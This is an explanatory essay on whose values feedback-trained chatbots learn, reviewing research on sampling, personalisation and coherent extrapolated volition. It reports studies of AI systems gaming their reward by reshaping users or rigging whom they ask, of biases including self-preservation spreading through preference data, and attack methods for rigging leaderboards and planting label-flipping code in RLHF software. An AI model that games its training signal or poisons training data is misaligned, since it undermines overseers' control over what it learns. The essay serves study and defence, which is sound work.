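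Fleisig and colleagues repeated the exercise on about 100,000 votes. They tested a simple rule of voting for the chosen model when it appeared and otherwise for the worse answer. With up to 10,000 such votes, models rose by as many as 15 places, and a more elaborate method raised them by as many as 20. They also steered the ranking with honest votes. One model rose from 33rd to 18th when they added comparisons in Hungarian, a language in which it did well. A strategyproof rule would not prevent this, because nobody misreports their preferences.

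These experiments show that the scoring rule rewards false votes, but not that anyone has cast them. Both teams used stored votes rather than the live site. *Exploring and Mitigating Adversarial Manipulation of Voting-Based Leaderboards* (2025) also describes work with Chatbot Arena's developers on defences such as logins and tests for bots, which should make rigging much more expensive. Fleisig and colleagues found that rigging a larger leaderboard takes more votes, roughly in proportion to its size. A rise of two or three places took fewer than 2,000 votes in their data, so it might take about 100,000 on the site's main text leaderboard, which has more than 5 million votes.

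A company that rigs a leaderboard also has a different motive from the tenant who reports 16, since it wants customers and the tenant wants better letters. The cases overlap when developers train models on leaderboard votes, because a false vote then affects what a model learns as well as its rank. To find out whether sincere people exaggerate, researchers could tell half of a group of annotators that their ratings will shape a chatbot everyone uses, then compare those ratings with the other half's.

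## Can the developer or the AI itself change whose values are learned?

Both can change whose values are learned, even if every participant answers honestly. A developer decides who gives feedback, what they judge and how much each judgement counts. An AI system affects which users stay and what they come to like, and it usually writes the answers that people compare. Developers make these choices in every training run, while the evidence about the AI's influence comes mostly from simulations and from models that researchers built to show the problem.

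### What the developer decides

*AI Alignment at Your Discretion* (Buyl, Khalaf and colleagues, 2025) points out that OpenAI chose InstructGPT's contractors partly by how well they agreed with its own researchers. Suppose 60 of 100 applicants prefer conciliatory letters to landlords, as the researchers do, and 40 prefer firm ones. If 80% of the first group and 40% of the second pass a test of agreement, the developer hires 48 people from the first group and 16 from the second. People who prefer conciliatory letters then make up 75% of the contractors, compared with 60% of the applicants, before anyone rates an answer.

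Instructions can also replace annotators' own values. Anthropic largely let its early annotators decide for themselves what "helpful" and "harmful" meant. PKU-SafeRLHF, the dataset about harmful responses, contains separate judgments of which of two answers was better overall, which was more helpful and which was safer. An annotator who thinks a frank answer is better may still have to mark the cautious one as safer.

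Buyl and colleagues measured how much the priorities in human verdicts change with the question the judges are asked. They took 21 principles, such as "be helpful" and "reject cruelty", and had GPT-4o judge which answer in each pair followed each principle better. When two principles favoured different answers, the human verdict showed which principle took priority, and the researchers used these results to rank the principles. Compared with the ranking from the general verdicts, the ranking from the "more helpful" verdicts reversed the order of 26% of all pairs of principles, and the ranking from the "safer" verdicts reversed 32%. The developer's choice of which verdicts to train on will therefore change the priorities the AI learns.

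The developer also picks the topics, and can leave out a subject such as debt, just as a skewed sample can. The developer decides how much weight to give each signal, and in Meta's experiment, different weights on the same heart reactions produced two different chatbots. The developer also decides which data to exclude. Cursor had a rule for discarding failed commands, and a company that sends complaints about serious harm to its legal department may be excluding those complaints too.

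### The case for letting developers choose

A developer who made no such choices would hand control to the users who leave the most ratings. If ten users leave 100 ratings each and 990 users leave one each, the ten supply just over half of the ratings. To correct this, someone has to decide to count each person equally.

Written principles can't settle everything either. In the two datasets that Buyl and colleagues studied, the principles conflicted on 15% to 20% of the pairs of answers, and on many others none favoured either answer. The researchers compare annotators to judges and quote the Israeli jurist Aharon Barak's view that "society cannot attain the rule of law without a measure of discretion."

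They object to discretion that nobody examines. Courts build up precedents slowly, and other courts can review them, whereas a choice made in training can affect millions of conversations at once. They want developers to document these choices and the reasons for them, and to publish measurements of how annotators used their discretion.

When GPT-4o judged that all the relevant principles favoured the same answer, annotators of Anthropic's harmlessness data still chose the other one 29% of the time. Buyl and colleagues call these choices arbitrary. Some may have been careless, but some annotators may have cared about something missing from the list of principles, or GPT-4o may have misjudged the answers. A developer who deleted these choices as errors would be replacing people's judgement with GPT-4o's.

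### Training software that reverses labels

Developers often train models with software that somebody else wrote. TRL, an open-source library for RLHF, had more than 8 million downloads by early 2025. In *LLM Misalignment via Adversarial RLHF Platforms*, Entezami and Naseh showed how such software could change whose preferences a model learns without the developer's knowledge.

The malicious version contains a small classifier that detects a chosen subject, in this case hate speech. If the customer's data include comparisons on that subject, the software swaps the preferred and rejected answers in some of them and then trains as usual. Customers working on other subjects get normal results, which makes the software look trustworthy.

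The researchers used 6,192 comparisons, a quarter of which involved hate speech. Reversing all the hate-speech comparisons lowered one reward model's accuracy from 65.7% to 59.1% and another's from 66.7% to 63.4%. Reversing only a quarter of them, or about 6% of the dataset, lowered accuracy by one or two percentage points, which a customer could easily overlook. The language models trained with these reward models still behaved noticeably differently.

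This shows that the attack can work, but not how much harm it would do. The language models had fewer than a billion parameters, and the researchers judged their output with an untampered reward model that was right only about two thirds of the time. They reported no real-world case. A customer could look for such tampering by training a second reward model with unrelated software and comparing the two models' scores on each subject.

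### How dissatisfied users disappear from the data

A developer can also lose part of the feedback sample without deciding to. Suppose a chatbot serves 40% of its users badly, and each month 80% of this minority stay, compared with 95% of the majority. After a year, 0.8¹² or 7% of the minority remain, compared with 0.95¹² or 54% of the majority. Of every 100 original users, about 3 from the minority and 32 from the majority are left, so the minority makes up about 8% of those remaining. New users reduce the effect but don't remove it. If 40% of a steady stream of newcomers belong to the minority, its share eventually settles at about 14%.

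This calculation keeps the departure rates fixed. If the developer retrains the chatbot on the users who are left, it may serve the minority even worse and drive more of them away. Hashimoto, Srivastava and colleagues (2018), in *Fairness Without Demographics in Repeated Loss Minimization*, modelled this loop with the equation

next λₖ = λₖ × ν(Rₖ) + bₖ

where λₖ is the number of users in group k, Rₖ is the model's average error for them, ν(Rₖ) is the share who stay when the error is that large, and bₖ is the number of newcomers.

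"Fairness Without Demographics in Repeated Loss Minimization" proves that ordinary training, which minimises the average error across current users, can make a fair model unfair. In one of its examples, adapted here to a chatbot that writes letters for tenants, 1,000 tenants want a very gentle letter (−1 on a scale of firmness) and 1,000 want a very firm one (+1). The chatbot writes letters at the average, 0, and the error is the squared distance from what a tenant wants. Each group loses 632 people per round and gains 632 newcomers, so both stay at 1,000.

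Now suppose chance makes the groups 1,020 and 980, with the firm side ahead. The average moves to 0.02, so slightly more of the firm side stay and slightly fewer of the gentle side do. After one round the gap has grown from 40 people to 44, and it keeps growing until the chatbot serves only one side. Whether this happens in general depends on how strongly a change in the mix of users affects each group's error, and how strongly that error affects how many users leave.

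Hashimoto and colleagues also simulated two groups of equal size sharing one classifier, a program that sorts items into categories. At first the classifier was about equally accurate for both groups, but in most runs its accuracy for one group fell rapidly after about 300 rounds.

Their remedy, distributionally robust optimisation, concentrates on the examples with the largest errors. It ignores errors below a threshold and penalises the rest by the square of the amount above it. With a threshold of 0.5, an error of 0.4 adds no penalty, an error of 0.7 adds 0.04 and an error of 1.5 adds 1. The developer doesn't need to know who belongs to which group, but has to decide how small a group to protect. In the simulation, the method kept accuracy at about 80%.

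The researchers then tested the remedy with an autocomplete tool. They had 1,000 online workers retype tweets in either African-American English or Standard American English and say whether they would keep using the tool, then used the answers to simulate the loop. For the African-American English tweets, the remedy raised median satisfaction from 3.7 to 4.0 out of 5 and the share who would stay from 70% to 85%. It made results slightly worse for the Standard American English tweets. The researchers assigned the tweets, so the workers did not necessarily speak the dialect they typed, and the departures were simulated, not observed in real users.

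This remedy conflicts with the filters for saboteurs described earlier, because it gives extra weight to the unusual feedback that those filters discard. Hashimoto and colleagues acknowledge that an attacker's examples can easily resemble those of a badly served minority, and they don't know whether one method can both resist attackers and protect minorities.

### When losing users improves the score

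In that loop, the model loses users as a side effect of its errors. But some systems score better after driving away the people who are hardest to serve. In *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*, Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020) simulated a news recommender scored on how well it predicted which articles users would click. It could raise its score by predicting better or by changing its users. Seeing an article increased a user's interest in that topic, and users with little interest in the top article became less likely to return.

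The researchers had built these effects into the simulation, so some change was inevitable, but they wanted to know whether the training method made it worse. In one version, they trained 20 recommenders in parallel and regularly replaced the lowest-scoring fifth with copies of the highest-scoring. Predictions became accurate sooner, but users' interests changed more and the mix of users changed faster. Typically only one type of user remained after a few hundred steps. Both versions scored recommenders the same way, but copying the highest scorers favoured recommenders whose earlier actions had made their users more predictable.

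Krueger and colleagues tried moving the recommenders between separate user populations, so that none would benefit from the changes it had caused. This worked in two simpler tests but not in the news simulation. Companies such as GitHub also select by results when they try many candidate models on real users and keep the best. If their tests are too short for users to change or leave, this particular problem should be small.

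### An agent that chooses whom to ask

An AI could also influence what it learns by choosing whose opinion to ask for. For example, a chatbot that decided when to show its rating buttons could show them only after friendly conversations. In *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online*, Armstrong, Leike and colleagues (2020) worked out when a system that learns its goal while pursuing it has a reason to do this.

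In one example, an agent must find out whether it should become a banker or a doctor, and it adopts the answer of whichever parent it asks first. Succeeding as a banker earns 10 points and succeeding as a doctor earns 1. If the agent knows that its mother would say "banker" and its father would say "doctor", it can choose its own goal by choosing whom to ask. It will ask its mother, because succeeding as a banker earns more points.

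The researchers call a learning process riggable if the agent's behaviour can change, on average, which goal it ends up with. The process is unriggable if, at every stage, the sum

Σ P(h | π) × R(h)

is the same for every policy π, meaning every way the agent might act from then on. The sum runs over all complete histories h of actions and observations. P(h | π) is the probability of a history under that policy, and R(h) is the average of the possible goals after that history, weighted by how likely the process makes each one.

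A stricter condition is that the process is uninfluenceable, meaning that the right goal depends only on facts about the world, which the agent can discover but not change. For instance, if the parents always agree, asking either one reveals what both think.

A process can be unriggable and still open to influence. Suppose each parent is equally likely to give either answer, independently of the other. Each goal then has a 50% chance whichever parent the agent asks, so the agent can't make banking more likely. But if the parents would give different answers, the agent's choice of parent still determines the goal.

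Armstrong and colleagues proved that every uninfluenceable process is unriggable, and that an agent with an unriggable process will never choose a course of action that is certain to be worse for every goal it might adopt. An agent with a riggable process may. If asking the mother lost the agent a point whatever the goal, the agent would still ask her, because it would end up with 9 points as a banker instead of 1 as a doctor.

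A designer can make a learning process uninfluenceable by telling the agent to pursue the goal it would have learned if it had followed a fixed default plan. The researchers tested this on a small grid, where the default was to ask the mother. The table shows each agent's average score on the goal the mother would have named. Every move lowered the score by 0.1 points.

| What the parents would say | Ordinary agent | Agent with the default plan |
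|---|---|---|
| Mother "banker", father "doctor" | 9.5: asks the mother, although it knows her answer | 9.9: goes straight to the money |
| Both "doctor" | −0.1: avoids asking and takes the money | 0.9: goes straight to the stethoscope |
| Each equally likely to say either | 2.45: asks the father, who is nearer | 5.0: asks the mother |
| Always the same, but unknown | 5.2: asks the father | 5.2: asks the father |

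In the second row, the ordinary agent knows that either parent would say "doctor". But as long as it doesn't ask, it treats both goals as equally likely, so it expects more points from the money.

Armstrong and colleagues say that a process people can modify while it runs will almost certainly be riggable, so this protection requires designers to settle a great deal in advance, including exactly what counts as "asking" and as a "parent". This conflicts with a main attraction of human feedback, that people can correct a system as they discover its faults. The guarantee also doesn't show that the default is good. The agent in the experiment followed the mother because the researchers had chosen her, so preventing the AI from choosing whose values to learn leaves that choice to the developer.

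### When the model writes the answers people compare

Most chatbots don't choose who rates them, but in RLHF the model being trained usually writes the answers that people compare. Hahm, Hadfield-Menell and Lee (2026) showed in *Alignment Tampering* how a bias in those answers can enter the preference data and grow. This can happen without the model intending anything or knowing that it is in training, although the word "tampering" suggests intent.

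The researchers taught a 7-billion-parameter model to combine a pointless habit with good answers. When a prompt contained "can you", the model was meant to write a good answer mentioning "AI" half the time and a poor answer without the word the other half. GPT-4.1, standing in for human annotators, ranked four answers to each of 5,120 prompts, and the researchers paired the best with the worst. When only one answer in a pair mentioned AI, GPT-4.1 preferred that answer more than 99% of the time. Human judges in a survey preferred it about 96% of the time.

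GPT-4.1 chose the version without the word "AI" in 79% of otherwise similar pairs, so it was not drawn to the word itself. But the comparisons didn't include its reasons, so the reward model learned to reward the word along with the quality GPT-4.1 preferred. The reward model scored the version with "AI" higher in 77% of similar pairs. After training with either RLHF or DPO, the share of the model's answers that mentioned AI rose from 19% to nearly 100%.

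More harmful habits spread in the same way. The researchers built models with biases such as promoting Tesla, claiming that one sex was superior or trying to preserve themselves. Each bias became more common when a reward model picked the best of several answers. Habits spread only when the answers that showed them tended to be better. When answers with the word "AI" were slightly better, picking the best of 16 raised the word's frequency from 11% to 33%, but when they were no better, the frequency did not rise.

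The preference data could also pass the habit to models that had never had it, though less strongly. Mentions of AI rose from 10% to 21% in one such model and from 11% to 15% in another. Even when the tainted comparisons made up only 5% of an otherwise ordinary dataset, a reward model trained on it favoured the habit about as much as one trained on the original tainted data.

None of the defences removed the bias without a loss of quality. Two reward models designed to ignore irrelevant features limited mentions of AI to 59% and 67% of answers, but the trained chatbots beat the original in only 64% and 70% of comparisons. A third design produced a chatbot that won more than 90% of comparisons but mentioned AI in every answer. Repeatedly collecting new comparisons and retraining the reward model eventually suppressed the habit but slowed the improvement in quality.

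Hahm and colleagues leave open whether such a link between bias and quality arises in ordinary training. Meta's chatbot, which repeatedly said goodbye, is a similar case with real users, but there the link came from when people leave hearts, not from better answers.

### Can feedback that a system has shaped still count as evidence?

A system can change people's preferences as well as the record of them, so even an honest, complete record may reflect the system's influence. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of Bob, who doesn't want to see conspiracy theories but would want to if the AI turned him into a believer. He values the first exposure at −100 and each later one at +100. An AI that adds up his reactions as they occur will convert him if it has more than two chances to show him such material. One response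 is to trust only what people wanted beforehand, but the paper shows why this can fail too.

Following Bob's original wishes prevents this. But if he already believes in conspiracy theories when the AI first learns his preferences, the AI will keep showing them to him. The same rule could also lead a therapy chatbot to encourage unhealthy habits of thought that a user would otherwise have outgrown. Carroll and colleagues compared eight ways of deciding which of a person's changing preferences should count. Each either risked rewarding unwanted influence or was so cautious that the AI could do nothing in many situations. The researchers still think acceptable compromises are possible, because people manage to help one another without a theory that settles the question.

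Kanwal and Tran (2026), in *Constructive Alignment*, go further and doubt that there is an uninfluenced preference to recover. They cite decades of research in which people's preferences depended on the wording of a question, the other options offered and their own earlier choices. On this view, asking for a rating influences the answer. They therefore argue that developers should govern how an AI changes people's preferences over time, and allow changes that people endorse on reflection and that don't depend on manipulation or false beliefs.

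Gorman and Armstrong (2022) argue in *The dangers in algorithms learning humans' values and irrationalities* that separating people's values from their mistakes requires assumptions that behaviour can't supply. They simulated a video recommender that knew both what users enjoyed and which tricks kept them watching. Users finished 77% of its videos, but the average value to them was −2.4, meaning they would have been better off doing something else. When a recommender always chose the video each user would like best, users finished only 46%, but the average value was +3. The researchers chose the formula for value, so these numbers illustrate the argument and don't measure real viewers.

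A developer would treat the same rating differently under each of these positions. Suppose two tenants come to prefer firm letters after months with a chatbot. One has learned from it that tenants have more legal protection than expected, while the other has repeatedly been told that all landlords are enemies. Trusting only earlier preferences would discard both new preferences, and trusting current ones would accept both. Kanwal and Tran's standard would accept the first and probably reject the second, but the two ratings look identical in the data. To apply that standard, the developer would need to know what the chatbot had told each tenant, whether it was true, and whether the tenant still preferred firm letters after hearing the other side from someone else.

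## Should a system's users be the ones who set its values?

A chatbot's users have a strong claim to decide how it serves them, but a much weaker one to decide how it treats other people. Training a shared model on their feedback gives them influence over both. For example, tenants who use a chatbot to write to their landlords might reward it for keeping letters short, which is a matter of taste, but they might also reward it for exaggerating a leak, which affects the landlords who receive the letters.

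### What users know

Users live with many of the consequences of a chatbot's answers, and they usually know more than anyone else about what they need. A tenant who asks for a letter to a landlord may know that the landlord is an old friend, or that the last letter started a row, while a paid annotator judging the chatbot's draft doesn't know either of these things. If users don't set the system's values, someone else must, and in practice that is the company, which has its own interests.

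Users also bring real tasks. In *The Era of Real-World Human Interaction*, Meta researchers used WildChat, a public collection of more than a million ChatGPT conversations. In 26.5% of user messages, people asked ChatGPT to try again and gave some sign of what was wrong. The researchers had an 8-billion-parameter Llama model use these complaints to rewrite the answers, then trained it with DPO to prefer the rewrites. They also gave the model a short description of each user's tastes, inferred from that user's conversations.

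Ten people compared answers from the trained and original models, and preferred the trained model's 73% of the time. But training without the complaints produced much of the improvement. An AI judge compared each model's answers with ChatGPT's. The original Llama model won 32.5% of the time, a model trained on answers rewritten without the complaints won 46.3%, and the model trained on answers rewritten with them won 52.0%. The complaints account for about 6 of the 20 points gained. They might help more in ordinary use, because WildChat's users were complaining about ChatGPT's answers, which the researchers had replaced with Llama's.

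Feedback from 1,268 users improved the model more than the same amount from ten users, so drawing on a wider range of people helped. But the users did not fully determine what the model learned. In another comparison, training on rewrites filtered with reward models raised the model's score by 23.4 points, while training on unfiltered rewrites raised it by only 2.5.

An AI judge may also undervalue what users contribute. Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (*User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect*, 2026) had two models revise faulty answers with and without a complaint. In 2,000 cases, another model had planted an error in a good answer and written the complaint. In 1,000 more, the complaints came from real conversations. Gemini 3 Flash dealt with the problem in 89% of the real cases when it saw the complaint and 70% when it didn't. For the much smaller Qwen3-8B, the figures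 were 53% and 26%.

The researchers then selected the cases where only the revision made with the complaint had solved the problem. They asked a stronger model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, to choose the better revision or declare a tie. When Gemini 3 Flash had written the revisions, Gemini 3.1 Pro chose the successful one in 34% of the real cases and 55% of those with planted errors. It seemed to favour stylistic changes over substantive corrections.

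The figures for real complaints are not very reliable. Another AI judged whether each revision had solved the problem by checking whether it did what the user asked, which favours revisions written with access to the request. Its verdicts agreed with a human check only a little more often than chance (a kappa of 0.24, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement). For planted errors, kappa was 0.81, so the 55% figure is more reliable, although a model had written those complaints. The researchers revised answers but did not train a model on the results.

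Both papers support listening to users about whether an answer worked, but neither tested whether users are good judges of what a chatbot should do to other people.

### People without a vote

Suppose an AI helps a tenant get £100 off the rent by reporting a leak that doesn't exist. The landlord loses that £100 and spends another £50 on an inspection. The tenant presses thumbs-up, which counts as a success in the data, although the tenant and landlord together are £50 worse off. More feedback from tenants would not reveal the landlord's loss.

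Future people can't rate an AI's outputs. Gabriel, a philosopher at DeepMind, points out in *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment* (2020) that an AI that follows present people's preferences will protect future people only as far as present people care about them, and they probably care less about more distant generations. He therefore thinks future people's welfare should count in its own right.

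Becoming a user takes money, a connection and a language the chatbot handles well, and none of these makes a person's values more deserving of influence. The user population also changes quickly. *PRISM-X* (Kirk, Liu and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 530 people in late 2023 and again in September 2025, and the share who used language models daily rose from 5% to 32%. A model trained on regular users in 2023 would have learned from a small group of early adopters, even within this sample of people who take part in online research.

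Using a chatbot is also different from agreeing to govern other people. Someone who reacts with a heart to a chatbot's friendly goodbye may not know that this affects the responses strangers receive, and the strangers have not agreed to it. Gabriel argues that a vote can make a decision legitimate because people have actively endorsed it. Chatbot ratings lack this authority because they don't give people equal weight and the people who leave them may not know they are deciding anything.

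As the research on flattery showed, users may also prefer answers that are bad for them. Gabriel adds a further caution from the economist Amartya Sen, that deprived people often learn to want less. A tenant who has never known a landlord to repair anything may give a chatbot's meek letter a good rating because a firm one seems pointless. Training on that rating would teach the chatbot to write letters that reflect the tenant's low expectations.

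It may not be clear who the user is. In *AI alignment with humans… but with which humans?* (2022), the evolutionary psychologist Geoffrey Miller gives the example of a household robot that serves two parents, a teenager, a toddler and a grandparent with Alzheimer's disease. In another of his examples, the Pentagon buys an AI to advise an army platoon. The AI learns from a lieutenant and sergeants, whose attitudes to risk may differ from those of the ordinary soldiers. Enemy soldiers and thousands of civilians are also nearby. One reply to the post defends alignment with the buyer for limited systems, such as an AI that helps to run traffic lights, but every driver who waits at those lights has an interest in how they work.

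Giving everyone a say in everything would cause problems too. Gabriel warns that people have preferences about other people's private lives, including their sexuality. If those preferences counted, a disapproving majority could stop a chatbot from answering a gay teenager's questions. Someone who receives a dishonest letter has a much stronger claim to a say than someone who dislikes what a stranger discusses with a chatbot.

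### Starting from all of humanity

*Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (Yudkowsky, 2004) asks whose wishes should guide a future AI powerful enough to reshape the world, and rejects giving special weight either to the people who build the AI or to those who happen to use it. In one of the essay's examples of failure, people press a reward button when an AI pleases them. The AI makes the button its goal and ends up filling the solar system with records of reward.

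Yudkowsky describes a man, Fred, who asks for box A because he believes it contains a diamond, but the diamond is in box B. Giving him box A would respect his decision but not his volition, which is what he would choose if he knew the facts. Coherent extrapolated volition, or CEV, applies this idea to all of humanity. The AI would predict what people would want if they knew more, thought faster, were closer to the people they wish they were and had "grown up farther together". It would act where these predicted wishes agreed.

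Yudkowsky names three things that weaken a prediction of a person's future wishes: spread, when the wishes are unpredictable; muddle, when they contradict one another; and distance, when the person today would struggle to understand them. Under his rules, agreement depends on how strong and clear a preference is as well as how many people hold it, so a weak, muddled preference held by 60% of humanity might lose to a strong, clear one held by 10%. Preventing something should also require less agreement than making something specific happen. Yudkowsky was already revising these rules while writing the essay, and came to worry that requiring compromise would make it too hard to replace a bad starting procedure.

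The argument for including everyone rests on a thought experiment. Yudkowsky imagines advising al-Qaeda members who are building such an AI and sincerely want to avoid a terrible mistake. Telling them to adopt an American atheist's values would be useless. But he could advise them to allow for their own errors and include the whole world, and they would want him to do the same. A rule that people would want their opponents to follow can't give extra weight to the AI's programmers, and the same reasoning counts against giving extra weight to its users.

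Yudkowsky adds that including everyone would give groups less reason to fight over who controls the AI. Extrapolation would also leave room for moral progress. An AI that permanently followed the majority opinion of a slave-owning society would have preserved slavery, and people today may accept practices that their descendants will find just as shocking.

Yudkowsky argues against giving each person an AI that follows that person's wishes. A collective process could later decide to hand control to individuals, but separate individual processes would have no way to rewrite the rules between them, so any mistake in those rules would be permanent. Infants are a difficult case because an AI that followed only an infant's wishes might not help it grow into an adult.

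In the essay, Yudkowsky favours much more deference between people. If Fred has heard the argument and still disagrees, a friend should accept his answer, because people are bad at guessing what others would want and too fond of interfering. This is also sound advice for today's chatbots and their makers. It supports letting users decide about their own lives, even though Yudkowsky would not let them decide for humanity.

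### The weaknesses of extrapolation

Coherent extrapolated volition (CEV) has no precise definition. Yudkowsky's essay describes what the prediction should achieve but calls the method "something complicated", and he admits that the remaining problems "may be impossible or ill-defined". A detailed enough simulation of a person might itself be a person, and avoiding such simulations could bias the results. Yudkowsky labels the essay obsolete because he had confused a procedure for asking what humanity wants with a description of a pleasant world to live in. LessWrong Wiki's *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* therefore overstates the matter when it says that he considered the idea obsolete almost at once. Arbital's later summary, *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)*, still presents CEV as a goal for very advanced AI, but only for developers who are extremely confident that they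 can give an AI complicated goals.

People's wishes may also not converge, since people can agree on all the facts and still want different things. Yudkowsky expects knowledge to settle many disputes, and thinks that goodwill towards everyone adds up across people while the hatreds of rival groups cancel out. But he accepts that humanity may want nothing coherent, in which case the AI should shut down safely. Agreement could be dangerous too. If 80% of people turned out to be selfish even after extrapolation, they might vote to exclude the other 20%. The essay's safeguard is a "Last Judge" who could look at the predicted outcome and stop the project but not change the result, which gives one person a veto over what humanity has supposedly chosen.

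Somebody must also decide whom to include. Yudkowsky starts with the humans now alive and lets them decide about chimpanzees, but concedes that "the decision to hand decisions to humanity is still a decision." In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom considers, as one option, starting with the adults alive when the project begins and letting their extrapolated wishes determine whether to include future people, animals or digital minds. Those left out at first might still do well if the adults were generous. But if the AI acted only on broad agreement, an ungenerous minority could block their protection.

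Bostrom also considers having the AI rule out whatever is morally wrong and follow humanity's extrapolated wishes among the remaining options. This would protect the people left out, provided the AI could work out what morality forbids.

No company can calculate humanity's extrapolated wishes, so developers can't use coherent extrapolated volition (CEV) to decide how to train a chatbot. But they can still use the thought experiment behind it to ask whether they would accept their own rule for choosing whose feedback counts if a company with opposite values applied that rule.

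### Principles that people could accept as fair

Gabriel looks for principles that people can accept while they still disagree about morality. This doesn't require predicting what an improved humanity would want. It also doesn't involve building the true moral theory into an AI. Even if someone found that theory, other reasonable people would remain unconvinced, and the AI would be imposing it on them.

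Human rights are a promising starting point, because African, Islamic, Western and Confucian traditions all offer reasons to support them. The broadest agreement covers protection from harm, which forbids some actions but gives an AI little guidance about what to do instead. Rights to goods such as health care give more guidance but have less support. Agreement on principles for AI can also hide disagreement about what they mean. Gabriel cites a review of 84 sets of ethical guidelines that found five shared principles, including fairness and privacy, but the guidelines interpreted them very differently. Companies produced the largest share of the documents, and Africa, Central Asia, and South and Central America were underrepresented.

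Gabriel also applies the philosopher John Rawls's "veil of ignorance", which asks what rules people would choose if they didn't know their own beliefs or place in society. Someone who didn't know whether they would be the tenant or the landlord would probably let the chatbot argue firmly for repairs but not let it make up a leak. Gabriel thinks people behind the veil would want AI to be safe, and might insist that it benefit the worst-off. But real people can't forget who they are, so the answer depends on who does the thought experiment and how they imagine other people's lives.

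People could instead choose principles by voting and public discussion. Every voting rule has problems, and someone must decide who votes, but voting would give the principles a kind of consent that neither the veil of ignorance nor collected ratings can provide. Gabriel suggests combining these approaches, and warns against tying AI too closely to present-day morality, which may contain serious errors.

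Miller doubts that an AI could be aligned with humans in general, because their interests conflict at every level from the family to the nation. One commenter replied that some improvements, such as saving people from cancer, would still please almost everyone. Miller answered that billions of people regard death as natural and necessary, and might see an AI that greatly extended life as evil. But Miller also cites evidence that most people in most cultures consider murder worse than assault, and assault worse than theft. Such agreement could support limits on serious harm, even if it can't settle what a chatbot should say about death.

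### Letting users decide personal matters

A developer could let users control personal matters within limits that a wider group has set. Gabriel describes a version of this based on John Stuart Mill's harm principle, under which people may do as they wish unless they harm someone else. This arrangement would address much of the complaint that users decide how the system treats strangers, because one person's preference for short answers would no longer shorten everyone else's.

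Much feedback concerns personal preferences. When Don-Yehiya and colleagues had an AI model sort real complaints, it judged that only 48% would apply to everyone who asked the same question. A human reviewer agreed with 86% of the verdicts checked. Someone who asks for a pasta recipe and then says it should be vegan, for example, is adding a personal requirement rather than pointing out a fault in the recipe. Tastes also differ widely. Among 5,000 WildChat users whom the Meta researchers examined, 60% seemed to prefer expert-level answers and 24% seemed to prefer answers a beginner could follow. A chatbot can give each group what it wants without harming the other.

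Kirk and colleagues tested how much personalised training helps. They invited back people from 52 countries who had rated chatbots for PRISM two years earlier. Each person talked to four models without knowing which was which. One was a generic Llama model with 8 billion parameters, and another was the same model after DPO training on everyone's PRISM ratings. During training, the third also learned a separate set of numbers for each person, which steered it towards that person's tastes. The last had no such training, but its instructions included a description of the person. The table shows how often people preferred each model's first answer to the other three, and how they rated whole conversations on a 100-point scale.

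| Model | First answer preferred | Rating compared with generic model |
|---|---|---|
| Trained on everyone's ratings and personalised | 31.8% | +5.8 |
| Trained on everyone's ratings | 28.5% | +4.3 |
| Generic | 22.0% | 0 |
| Given a description of the person | 17.7% | −3.6 |

Most of the benefit came from pooling a varied group's ratings, and personalised training added only about 1.5 points. Part of the benefit arose because both trained models wrote longer answers, which people tended to prefer. After adjustment for length, the personalised model kept a clear advantage over the generic one, while the pooled model lost much of its lead. The poor result for descriptions may not apply to the most capable models, which can make better use of descriptions.

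Training also made the models more sycophantic (by 0.5 points) and more inclined to act like a friend (by 0.6 points), as rated by an AI on ten-point scales. People gave higher ratings to conversations that showed more of either trait, even when the conversations were the same length. More flattery from the model also tended to bring slightly more from the user in the next message, and vice versa.

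Some preferences that seem to be only about style can therefore affect other people. Preferring a warm tone harms nobody, but a user who never wants to hear criticism may end up treating a partner or neighbour worse, as happened when people who received supportive replies became less willing to apologise. A limit that protected only third parties from direct harm would not prevent this, nor would it help users whose own judgement suffered.

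Asking users what they want may work better than inferring it from their reactions. When participants were shown the wishes for AI behaviour they had written two years earlier, in 2023, 92% agreed that these still reflected their preferences. They also found it more acceptable for an AI to learn from their stated preferences or ratings (74 on a 100-point scale) than from their chat history, demographics or psychological traits (52). A user who chooses "tell me when I'm wrong" in a settings menu could still be corrected on a day when flattery would feel better.

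PRISM-X did not test limits set by a wider group, so it can't show whether users would accept them. But with these small models, personalised training added so little benefit that the average user would have lost little if it had been restricted. A tenant could still choose how long and how firm a letter should be, while a rule against invented facts applied to every tenant. Landlords would need a say in that rule, perhaps through a panel that included them.

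## Would a representative sample do better?

A developer who asks a representative sample of people, instead of waiting for users to react, can correct much of the error that comes from who gives feedback. But the developer still has to decide which population the sample should represent, which answers to show people and how to combine their votes. In experiments at Meta, answers from 21 models were so alike that training on comparisons between them taught a chatbot very little about some common preferences.

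### What a fair sample repairs

In the earlier flattery example, the minority's preference won because people who liked flattery were three times as likely to leave a rating. If the developer instead picks 1,000 of the 100,000 people at random and gets an answer from all of them, about 600 will favour candour, and the result will rarely be off by more than three percentage points. People with a grievance can't add themselves to the sample, and each person counts only once, however often they leave ratings.

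Saboteurs also can't volunteer for a representative sample. If 1% of people are hostile, a sample of 1,000 will contain about ten of them, however many accounts they open. The honest members will outvote them whenever everyone judges the same answers.

Real samples fall short of this because people can decline to take part, so researchers often settle for volunteers who match the population on a few characteristics. Sana, Wu and Wells (2026) tested whether such a sample produces a better model in *Democratic Preference Alignment via Sortition-Weighted RLHF*. They used the kind of lottery that selects citizens' assemblies to draw a panel of 145 from 1,394 people whose ratings are in PRISM. The panel roughly matched American adults on age, gender, ethnicity, religion, education, employment and marital status. They then used DPO to train one copy of an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on everyone's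 ratings and another on the panel's.

GPT-5.2 judged which model's answers better followed 75 principles for AI that about 1,000 Americans had helped to write and vote on. The panel's model won 61.8% of the time, although it had learned from only a tenth as many comparisons.

Better representation may explain only a small part of this advantage. A third model was trained on everyone's ratings, with each person weighted by their chance of being drawn for the panel. Sana and colleagues prove that, averaged over many possible panels, training on a panel optimizes the same objective as this weighting. Yet the weighted model beat the unweighted one only 52.0% of the time. The researchers drew one panel, so its success may be partly luck. The panel's model also made about 20 passes through its small dataset, compared with two for the full group's model, but it stayed ahead when the researchers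 shortened its training.

### Representative of which population?

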